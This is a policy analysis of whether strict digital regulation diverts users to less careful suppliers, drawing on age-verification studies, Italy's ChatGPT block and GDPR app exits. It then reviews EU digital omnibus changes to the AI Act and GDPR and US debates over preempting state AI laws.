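The best evidence on how users respond comes from pornography sites. Since 2023, about half of American states have required these sites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Among the biggest sites, Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly every other state with such a law, while XVideos, whose owner is based in the Czech Republic, continued to operate without checks.

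Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state. They compared states that passed these laws with an estimate, built from states that had not, of what would have happened otherwise. They registered their hypotheses and method in advance, and the results held up across 3,200 variations of the analysis. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches changed as follows:

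| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub (complied or withdrew) | Down 51% |
| XVideos (did not comply) | Up 48.1% |
| VPN | Up 23.6% |
| "Porn" | Up 4.3% |

A virtual private network (VPN) makes a person appear to be browsing from somewhere else. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, the version published in 2026, reports the same figures for the two sites and for VPNs.

The 51% fall in searches for Pornhub and the 48% rise in searches for XVideos don't show how many people switched, because the two percentages have different bases. Google Trends scores each term from 0 to 100 against that term's own peak, so the scores don't show the number of searches. If Pornhub had 1,000 searches, it lost 510. If XVideos also had 1,000, it gained 480, or 94% of the loss, but if it had only 200, it gained 96, or 19% of the loss. Google Trends also locates people by internet address, so a Texan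 who uses a VPN to appear to be in New York drops out of the Texas figures without having stopped or switched.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured time instead. They used browsing records from about 550,000 American devices whose owners had agreed to tracking by the research company Comscore. Each device's recorded location stays the same when its owner turns on a VPN. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it had not, from 2022 to 2024. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the fall in searches. Before the laws, about half of the time spent on the 25 largest adult sites already went to sites that never complied, so the laws did not reach it. The other half, on complying sites, divided like this:

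| What happened to time on complying sites | Share |
|---|---|
| Continued on the same sites, probably through VPNs | 59% |
| Moved to sites that did not comply | 21% |
| Stopped | 21% |

The diversion rate was therefore about 21%. Nearly all of the diversion was to XVideos and its sister site XNXX, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites.

The 59% is an inference, because the records don't show who used a VPN. Some of that time may have been spent reading Pornhub's notice that it was blocked. If so, that time should have shrunk as people learned about the block, and it didn't. The panel includes only adults and misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktops.

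If users of the AI product responded as people in the panel did, 59% would still face the old harm rate of two per thousand, 21% would move to careless suppliers and face ten per thousand, and the rest would be safe because they had stopped. Harms per 100,000 original users would rise from 200 to about 320. The total would stay the same if careless suppliers harmed four users per thousand, twice the old rate. The study can't show whether the laws did more harm than good, because nobody has measured whether XVideos is worse for its users than Pornhub, and the panel excludes the children the laws were meant to protect.

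In Britain, by comparison, Pornhub stayed and checked ages when the law required it in July 2025. The BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* quotes a security researcher who thought some of the missing visitors were using VPNs, and so counted as foreign traffic, while the rest had moved to sites without checks. Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* reports estimates from the regulator Ofcom of about 650,000 daily VPN users before the rule, 1.5 million in mid-August and 900,000 in November.

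Accounts of where the other visitors went differ. According to Heise's *British visits to porn websites without age verification have skyrocketed*, the Washington Post found that 14 of 90 sites ignored the rule and that visits to all 14 rose sharply, in some cases to double or triple the previous year's number. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) studied 58 sites and found that traffic fell sharply at those with checks but stayed broadly stable at those without. Of the 17 without checks, ten grew, by between 8% and 365%. The biggest percentage rises were at sites that had started very small. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000, a gain equal to a tiny share of Pornhub's loss.

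Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14. Only five visited pornography sites both before and after the rule, too few to support a general conclusion. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but one 14-year-old boy who had previously visited only Pornhub then tried 25 sites. Ofcom concluded that the checks work at individual sites but not yet across the sector, because users move to sites without them.

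Enforcement can reverse some of this movement. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had responded by adding age checks or blocking British users. Ofcom now prioritises sites that are gaining users because they lack checks. The movement is more likely to last when regulators cannot enforce their decisions against the supplier, as happened when Clearview left its European fines unpaid.

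### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The closest AI equivalent is the Italian data protection authority's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares Italy with other European countries. It finds that more people searched for VPNs and more Italians used bridges, which are hidden entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Italian programmers' output fell at first but recovered within days. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity and finds that VPN searches returned to normal once the ban ended.

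Programmers may have recovered because they regained access to ChatGPT, found another tool or managed without one, and the studies can't separate these explanations. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), notes that no daily figures on VPN use were available and that many employers forbid VPNs on their networks.

Italy's month-long loss of normal access to ChatGPT is better evidence that users get around restrictions than that they move to less careful suppliers. People who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still using OpenAI's product, though without whatever protection the authority had wanted. Nobody counted how many Italians turned to a less careful chatbot. Any harm from the evasion should also be weighed against the safeguards OpenAI added before it restored access.

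### Which apps left after the GDPR

Developers can also leave the market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

Most of the data suggest that careless developers were more likely to leave than careful ones, so users were probably not pushed towards careless suppliers. Among apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. The apps that left had few users and had seldom been updated. Afterwards, the share of app use going to apps with sensitive permissions fell from 75% to 71%, although part of that fall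 continued an earlier trend.

However, asking for a sensitive permission does not reliably show carelessness, since a hiking app, for example, needs its user's location. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One developer had withdrawn several small apps to limit the risk, calling the legal position unclear. That looks like a careful developer leaving, which a count of permissions would not show.

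Kollnig and Binns, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), doubt that the GDPR caused most of the departures. Google was removing outdated apps at the time, including some that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could also explain why apps with sensitive permissions left faster. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store had no comparable drop, though its apps fell under the same law.

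Janßen and colleagues could not use a control group to test whether the GDPR drove apps out, because apps left everywhere. In the following year, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% of those from six countries outside the EU. They read this as evidence that the GDPR affected the whole world, but it would also fit Google removing apps worldwide. Their finding on new apps is stronger, because launches fell by about half on Apple's store too, though nobody can tell whether the developers who never launched would have been careful.

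### AI products withheld from Europe

In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, its new assistant, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple gave no date. Apple's earlier AI features had reached European iPhones about five months after American ones.

According to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026), Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. Apple said the act would require it to give rival assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. If so, competition law conflicts with privacy. A European Commission spokesman disputed Apple's account, saying that nothing in the act stops Apple from launching new products and that Apple had asked for an 18-month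 exemption instead of looking for a design that complied.

An iPhone owner in Munich who can't use Siri AI can still install ChatGPT or Gemini, whose makers answer to the same regulators. So although Europeans have lost a product, they haven't necessarily moved to a less careful supplier.

Some developers exclude Europeans through their licences. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence withheld the rights to the image-reading models from people living in the EU and companies based there, although they could still use products that others built with them. The Chinese company Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. These exclusions mainly affect developers who obey licences, because careless ones can download a reposted copy without mentioning it. The alternatives for those who comply are not necessarily worse, since the French company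 Mistral and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have both released capable models under permissive licences.

No one seems to have published a count of what excluded developers chose instead. Chinese open models have also become popular in the United States, where these licences exclude nobody, so the models' popularity in Europe is not evidence that the licences pushed developers towards them.

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 that AI users or developers moved to less careful suppliers. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers delay, which is a real harm, but doesn't show where users went in the meantime. The recruiter who pastes CVs into a general chatbot would at least be doing something common. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn covering 31 countries, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. But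 the survey covered countries with strict and loose rules alike, and many employees bring their own tools because their employer provides none, so the figure doesn't show that strict rules cause the practice.

Users seem most likely to move to less careful suppliers when they want exactly what a rule forbids, as with the EU's ban on systems that make abusive images. This seems less likely with hiring software, since few recruiters would choose a screener because it was biased, though they might choose a biased one because it was cheaper or needed less paperwork.

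### Rules that spread beyond their borders

A strict law can also improve suppliers' conduct in places it doesn't cover, if firms find it easier to sell one version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" after the EU's influence on products sold elsewhere.

Age checks have spread only a little beyond the places that require them. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-verification services on more than 500 websites visited from New York, which doesn't require them, compared with more than 1,500 in both Georgia and Texas, which do. But *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) reports that only two of 154 adult sites, visited from more than 20 jurisdictions, demanded proof of age everywhere. The New York figure counts sites where the software was present, and some may not make every visitor use it.

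Developers can easily limit some AI duties to one place, just as a website can limit an age check to visitors from one place. The CV company could show Colorado's notice only to applicants in Colorado. But if it retrained the screener without career gaps to satisfy a German customer, keeping the old model for Denver would mean maintaining two, so it would probably sell the new one to both customers. Rules about how developers build a system should therefore affect other places more than rules about what users see. Withdrawals can spread too. Janßen and colleagues found that apps missing from the German version of Google's store had also gone from versions for countries outside the EU.

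Business customers also have reason to avoid less careful suppliers, because they share the legal risk of using careless software. Employers that block VPNs on their networks make it harder for staff to use services that have withdrawn. Private users at home face neither obstacle. The pornography studies, which cover private users of free sites with close substitutes, probably overstate how readily companies would switch AI suppliers.

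### Separating overlap from strictness

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the effect of one strict rule, not several overlapping ones. Strictness alone can make many users give up, as Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*. They asked 1,635 adults to prove their age before seeing R-rated content, without telling them that the check was the subject of the experiment. Almost everyone (99%) completed a tick-box, but only 23% to 27% completed a check that required government ID. The experiment doesn't show whether those who gave up would have gone to another site.

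Privacy is the concern that most often conflicts with age checks, and Louisiana's experience suggests that a more private check can keep a supplier in the market. The state's system tells the site only that a visitor is over 18, and Pornhub stayed there. Most other states demanded more intrusive checks, and Pornhub left. But Lang and colleagues found that searches in Louisiana changed in much the same way as elsewhere, so the more private check did not keep the users.

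Overlap could still push a rule past the break-even point. In the example with 100,000 users, if the rule's strictness alone drives 10% of them to careless suppliers, harms fall from 200 to 190, so the rule still helps slightly. If duplicated paperwork under a second law then raises complying suppliers' prices and another 2% of the original users leave, harms rise to 208, which is worse than having no rule.

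These shares are invented, and estimating the real ones would require comparing suppliers under equally strict rules, some with one law to follow and others with several. The distinction matters because the authorities could win back the 2% by accepting one assessment for both laws, without removing any safeguard. Relaxing the rule to win back the 10% would raise the rate of harm among the users who had stayed.

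## European efforts to align the rules

The EU is considering several remedies for overlapping rules, including accepting one assessment for two laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed two packages of amendments, each called a digital omnibus because it changes several laws at once. One covered the AI Act and became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The other would change the GDPR and the rules on cookies and incident reporting, and lawmakers are still negotiating it.

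Delaying a law or exempting small firms from part of it reduces the burden of that law, and would help even a firm subject to no other law. The burden of overlap falls only if firms can reuse more work or spend less time reconciling differing requirements.

### How the AI package became law

The Commission published its AI proposal on 19 November 2025, after a four-week call for evidence. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. A March briefing on the negotiations between the European Parliament and Council reports strong support for simplification among respondents, although campaign groups opposed delaying the high-risk duties. Lawmakers were short of time because those duties would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026.

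The Council adopted its position on 13 March, and the European Parliament's committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9. The full Parliament approved the negotiated text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties it postponed would have begun.

Lawmakers changed much of what the Commission had proposed:

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
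|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for uses such as hiring | Start six months after the Commission confirms that standards are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Start 12 months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Training staff in AI | Governments and the Commission promote it; firms have no general duty | Firms must support it, but need not reach any set level |
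| Systems that a provider judges too minor to be high-risk | No registration | Registration with a shorter form |
| Marking AI-generated content from existing systems | Six more months | Four more months, to 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Mostly moves to machinery law |

They also added the ban on abusive images and kept the strict necessity test in the widened exception for bias testing.

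Business groups disagreed about when the duties should start. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted them to start only once standards and guidance were ready. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates. The CV company can now plan for December 2027, but the duties will start then even if the standards are not ready.

Keeping the registration duty was a win for campaign groups, who had written to lawmakers about it in February. A provider can still decide that its system does only a minor task and is exempt from the high-risk rules, but it has to register that claim. A similar register in New York would have shown researchers which employers considered themselves exempt from the hiring-audit law. Keeping a training duty, even a weak one, means firms will probably save less than the Commission estimated, because about half of the predicted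 AI Act savings came from dropping it.

### Delay and lighter duties

The delay addresses the late standards, but it does not remove duplication or resolve conflicts between the laws. For example, a German city that buys the screener in 2028 will need both a DPIA and a FRIA, as it would have in 2026.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. The paper calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only gained time. For hiring software, the new law does change little besides the deadline. A company that could not afford the required risk management, testing and documentation in August 2026 will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027. Good standards could make those requirements cheaper to meet, since some of the expense came from having to guess what they meant,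 but not if the standards are late again.

Digital rights groups such as EDRi object to the same delay for the opposite reason. If an AI screener rejects someone in early 2027, the high-risk rules don't protect that person, and the exemption for products already on the market can extend this gap by years.

Late relief can also penalise firms that complied on time. The companion proposal would exempt some cloud contracts signed before 12 September 2025 from rules that help customers switch provider. *Digital omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, points out that providers who had already renegotiated such contracts may have done so unnecessarily.

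The other broad remedy is to lighten duties for smaller companies. The July law extended several concessions from small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees. According to the European Commission's *Digital Package*, a set of questions and answers on the proposals, 8,250 more companies would benefit. The Commission put their total savings at €2.5 million a year, or about €300 per company.

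Those companies may use the simplified technical file, and their fines are now capped at the lower of the Act's two limits instead of the higher. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for most high-risk failures falls from €15 million to €3 million. Because fines apply only to violations, the lower cap mainly helps firms that don't comply.

The simplified quality management system helps the CV company more, but a small firm cannot use it if it has a "partner" or "linked" enterprise, which usually means that another business owns at least a quarter of it. The Commission must also write guidelines on which parts a firm may simplify, and the law sets no deadline for them. These concessions lower only the cost of complying with the AI Act. The company must still produce the same paperwork in a different form under the GDPR.

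### Products with their own safety law

Machinery makers got the most complete relief from overlapping rules. A factory robot that uses AI to stop its arm when a person comes near falls under the EU's machinery regulation, and it could also have been a high-risk system under the AI Act. In March a group of business organisations wrote to lawmakers that AI requirements for such products belong in the safety law that already governs them, and Parliament and the Council agreed in the case of machinery.

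Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to these machines. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council listed the rules the Commission must carry over, including those on training data, human oversight, quality management, logs and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

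A robot maker will therefore follow one law, and the public should keep similar protection if the Commission copies the requirements faithfully. The Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that similar changes planned for other laws, such as the one on medical devices, could leave the AI Act's safeguards without effect. Moving the rules sector by sector can also create new overlap for suppliers. A company that sells the same camera software to robot makers and hospitals may have to satisfy two versions of the AI rules.

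For other products with their own safety laws, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because those laws protect people equally well. Parliament or the Council can block any of these decisions. The July law also narrows the definition of a safety component, so a lift's AI is not high-risk as a safety component if it only shortens waiting times.

The CV company gets nothing from any of this. Hiring has no EU product safety law into which the AI rules could move.

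### One supervisor for the largest AI companies

The AI Office in Brussels now has sole power to enforce the AI Act against AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It has the same role for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If Google sold a CV screener based on its own Gemini model, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office and face one investigation under the Act instead of one in each country. National authorities still enforce the Act for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, courts and much of banking.

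The simpler arrangement therefore covers the companies that can most easily pay to comply without it, and excludes the CV company because it rents its model. It removes duplication only within the AI Act, since data protection authorities keep their own powers.

For AI on large platforms, EU lawmakers kept some duplication as a safeguard. Officials who collect information under the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, may use it in an AI Act case only if the company agrees. A company that refuses may have to answer the same questions twice, but it keeps some control over what each investigator knows.

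Having one supervisor could also weaken enforcement if that supervisor is overstretched. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must reply within four months. The law calls for "adequate resources" and leaves the amount to the EU budget.

### Guidance from both regulators

Most of the remaining friction for the CV company is between the AI Act and the GDPR. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a comparison updated in late October, still finds "tension and inconsistency" between them. Fazlioglu attributes this to the AI Act being a product safety law, while the GDPR protects individual rights directly.

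The joint guidelines that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) have been working on can't change either law, but companies would learn from them which interpretation regulators will accept. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) show the kind of question such guidance can settle. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to protect children, and the GDPR requires a legal basis for any personal data they use to do so. The Board accepts that the duty to protect children can be that legal basis if the processing is necessary and proportionate, but says this duty alone does not justify storing a user's age permanently.

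Similar guidance on the AI Act could settle how long the company may keep the screener's logs, or whether a new conformity assessment should prompt the city to review its DPIA. It could not help where the two laws require opposite things.

Guidance is also slow. The Board took just over a year to turn its draft on the DSA into final guidelines. At that pace, a joint draft on the AI Act published after November 2026 would still be a draft when the duties for hiring software begin. Bertin Martens, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, criticises the Commission's process for developing AI Act guidelines as slow and favourable to established companies. The July law sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety laws. The original Act also calls for guidelines on how it relates to other EU law, but sets no deadline.

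A company that can't wait may be able to get an answer through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which it tests a product under official supervision before selling it. Every EU country must have one by 2 August 2027, and data protection authorities take part where a project uses personal data. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act, or under the GDPR if the data protection authority helped supervise the project and gave guidance. People harmed during the tests can still sue. The sandbox is the closest thing in EU law to a single answer from both regulators, but it ends when the product goes on sale.

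### Counting work done for another law

Mutual recognition goes further than guidance because an authority accepts work done under one law as meeting another. Lawmakers have done this for cybersecurity. From 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring software start, the Cyber Resilience Act will set security requirements for devices and software products. A high-risk AI system that meets them will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers those requirements. This reduces duplicate work for companies that sell installable software. It probably won't help a company that offers a CV screener only through a website, because the Cyber Resilience Act mostly excludes such services.

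The July law only lets the city quote its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and neither can replace the other. If the GDPR and the AI Act fully recognized each other's assessments, a DPIA with some added questions, such as how staff will oversee the software, would satisfy both.

In the German city example, which uses invented hours, recognition would save only the time spent reconciling the two documents, because the city would still have to answer the FRIA's new questions. It would save 10 of the 85 hours for the first assessment and 9 of the 21 hours for each later update, so it would matter most for software that changes often.

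Two templates now under discussion could make it easier or harder for cities to avoid answering the same questions twice. The AI Office has to write one for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The Commission's companion proposal would have the European Data Protection Board write another for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), along with an EU-wide list of processing that requires a DPIA. If both templates used identical questions wherever they cover the same subject, cities could answer those questions once without any change to the AI Act.

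### A single portal for incident reports

The companion proposal's main remedy for duplicated reporting was a single EU portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An organisation would enter the facts once, and the portal would pass them to each authority entitled to them. It would cover the GDPR, NIS2 and laws on financial firms, critical services and digital identity, but not the AI Act. After the attack on the screener, the hospital group could have filed its data breach and cybersecurity notifications together, but the CV company would still have had to report discriminatory scoring outside the portal.

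| Plan | Where an organisation would report | Forms and deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | One EU portal | The portal itself would not change reporting duties |
| DIGITALEUROPE, February 2026 | One EU portal that also covers the AI Act | One form, due 72 hours after a firm confirms the incident |
| Six governments, March 2026 | National authorities, with an EU website to direct people to them | Align them first |
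| Council, October 2026 | An entry point in each country | Some steps towards common rules |

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued against an EU portal in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). National response teams help victims as well as collecting their reports, and the six governments feared that a distant portal would weaken that relationship. They also argued that most organisations operate in only one or a few countries and would gain little from an EU-wide system, and that a single database of every country's security failures would attract attackers.

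The Commission responded to security concerns by saying that neither it nor ENISA would see the reports unless a law already allowed it. Technical differences between countries seem to be a smaller obstacle. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes notes from a February workshop, which conclude that a portal could accommodate various legal and national requirements.

The six governments and DIGITALEUROPE disagree about the portal, but both make the more basic criticism that a single website saves an organisation little time if it leads to several different forms, deadlines and definitions. They seem right, because staff have to reconcile the differences between the forms during an attack.

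By June the Council was moving towards a compromise. Pisonero's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* describes a draft under which ENISA would run an information point and countries could set up their own compatible portals. CENTR, the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, supports national portals but warned that some governments were reducing those to information pages too. The position the Council finally took provides for national entry points. These could end double filing for a hospital that operates in one country, but a company attacked in five countries would still have to deal with all of them.

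### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The rest of the companion proposal has moved slowly. In June, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a group of governments led by Germany had it taken off the Council's agenda to gain more time. AAVIT, a Czech technology association, welcomed the postponement along with more than 30 other business associations. Businesses had also been complaining that simplification was too slow, a common theme in Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies from many sectors, as described in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026). Support for the postponement is consistent with that complaint if the associations thought the draft was getting worse.

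The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with Parliament can't start until Parliament has a position too. Its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). In mid-November the GDPR changes were still proposals.

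One of the Commission's proposals would have the GDPR confirm that developers can rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, with safeguards and an unconditional right for people to object. The Commission presents this as a clarification in line with an earlier opinion of the European Data Protection Board. The Council kept the idea and added safeguards for sensitive data. The change would make it clearer whether the CV company, which needs its own legal basis to train on its customers' CVs, can rely on legitimate interest.

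Campaign groups call the change a blanket permission. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, concludes that the Council wants to make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy. The critics' best argument is that a right to object protects only people who know that a company has their data. A job applicant who sent her CV to a city government, for example, may never have heard of the company that made the city's software. The change would resolve a real uncertainty in the developer's favour.

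The Council rejected a more radical Commission proposal to specify in the GDPR that data is not necessarily personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if someone else can. Under that definition, the GDPR might not have covered a company that keeps only the screener's logs and can't look up applicant 4417. The company could then have stored the logs for years to watch for drift, without any conflict over keeping them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, argued that companies would in effect decide for themselves whether the law applied to them.

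*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, accuses the Council of retreating from simplification and calls this a step in entirely the wrong direction. DIGITALEUROPE had considered the Commission's GDPR proposals broadly right, but described the package as a whole as "largely an administrative clean-up". It complained more about the data-sharing duties and cookie rules that the package left in place.

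Critics say the package weakens basic rights, and their case is strongest on access requests, which let people see the data an organisation holds about them. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Companies complain that people use these requests to gather evidence for unrelated disputes. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted his dental records to sue was entitled to a free first copy without giving a reason.

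A study by the European Trade Union Institute, covered in the German news site netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A job applicant who suspects that software marked her down could also make one, but the employer might refuse on the grounds that she was preparing a lawsuit. Employers that already answer such requests in full would save some time. Those with something to hide would gain more, since the applicant has no right to see the developer's bias tests.

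## American proposals for a single national rule

The EU can align its AI rules by amending them, since the same institutions wrote most of them. The United States has no general federal AI statute to amend, and much of the overlap comes from states legislating separately. Most American proposals therefore rely on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. How much preemption would help developers depends on how many state laws bind them and how much those laws differ, and the number politicians quote most often does not measure either.

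### How many state laws bind developers

As the White House's AI czar, David Sacks complained that the states were heading in fifty directions, citing about 1,200 state AI bills. Most bills fail, and most of those that pass don't regulate AI companies. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counts 144 AI-related laws enacted in 2025. Only 28 of them impose duties on private developers or deployers. Nearly half of the 144 deal with deepfakes, mostly by punishing people who make or share them.

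According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's note *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026), 44 states had at least one AI law by March. But Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, found that only 33 of 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025, in 12 states, bind developers or deployers. The true figure is probably a little higher, because MultiState counted 28 for 2025, which would leave only five for the previous two years, and California, Colorado, Illinois and Utah together passed at least that many in 2024 alone.

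States have kept passing AI laws since then. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new ones by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Adding those 20 to Hayden's 33 gives a little over fifty binding laws. The total is rough because the two counts use different definitions and some of the laws have not taken effect.

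Any one developer has to follow far fewer laws. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) describes the 26 binding laws the firm had found by that November, and only two seem to affect the CV company. Texas's HB 149 forbids using AI to discriminate unlawfully. California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### How far the laws differ

The company's real difficulty comes from laws that define its product differently. Five sets of rules could apply to the screener if it sold across the country:

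| Place | When the rules cover the screener | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Its score decides alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules a person | Annual bias audit, published; notice to candidates |
| Colorado | Its score "materially influences" the decision | Notice, explanation and human review; documentation from the developer |
| California, privacy rules | It replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Notice and, with exceptions, an opt-out |
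| Illinois | The employer uses it in hiring | No discrimination, including through proxies such as postcodes |
| Texas | Any use | No intentional discrimination; unequal results alone don't prove intent |

Suppose a recruiter reads every CV and gives the screener's score the same weight as experience and qualifications. Colorado's law probably covers that use, New York City's does not, and California's probably doesn't. An employer hiring in all three places needs a legal opinion on the same practice in each. But the duties don't contradict one another, so a company that paid for the audit and wrote the documentation could sell the same screener in all five places.

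According to Brennen, most of the 2026 chatbot laws build on those that California and New York passed the year before, and they differ mainly on age checks and parental supervision. California requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. A Florida bill proposed reminding all users every hour that the chatbot isn't human. A developer could satisfy both with a combined hourly reminder, but it would also interrupt users in the other 49 states.

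Tennessee's law is harder to reconcile with those of other states. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that the state has made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. A developer that trains its chatbot to respond kindly to suicidal users, as part of the protocol California requires, could be prosecuted in Tennessee if that counts as emotional support. Tennessee's legislature also passed a law that only commissioned a study of chatbot regulation.

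Nobody has measured what these differences cost AI developers, and the figures cited are for privacy laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include large technology companies, estimated in 2022 that fifty separate state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. Much of that cost would remain under a national law with the same duties, so the estimate overstates what a single rule would save. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups that has received funding from Google, reported in 2023 that each additional state privacy law could cost a start-up $15,000 to $60,000. That figure is closer to what businesses spend because state laws differ, but it relies on what start-ups told Engine, which campaigns for a national rule.

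### From a moratorium to a draft law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify which state laws it displaces, or courts can infer that it displaced a state law when nobody could obey both laws or when the federal rules leave no room for others. A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states be stricter, as the federal medical privacy rule does, or a ceiling, which does not. A moratorium stops states from acting, even if no federal rule replaces theirs.

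In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years and offered no federal protections in exchange. Colorado's governor, who was still trying to undo his own state's first AI act, supported the idea. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to keep a version in the bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Republicans then looked for another bill to carry similar language, as Quinlan (2025) reported that November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed.

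President Trump then tried to pressure the states without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund and gave several agencies until 11 March to act. Jung, who works for the think tank TechFreedom and favours federal rules, found that only the Justice Department had met the deadline. The department's task force soon joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

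In July, more than three months late, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado had already repealed the law. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. No court has yet ruled on the agency's theory.

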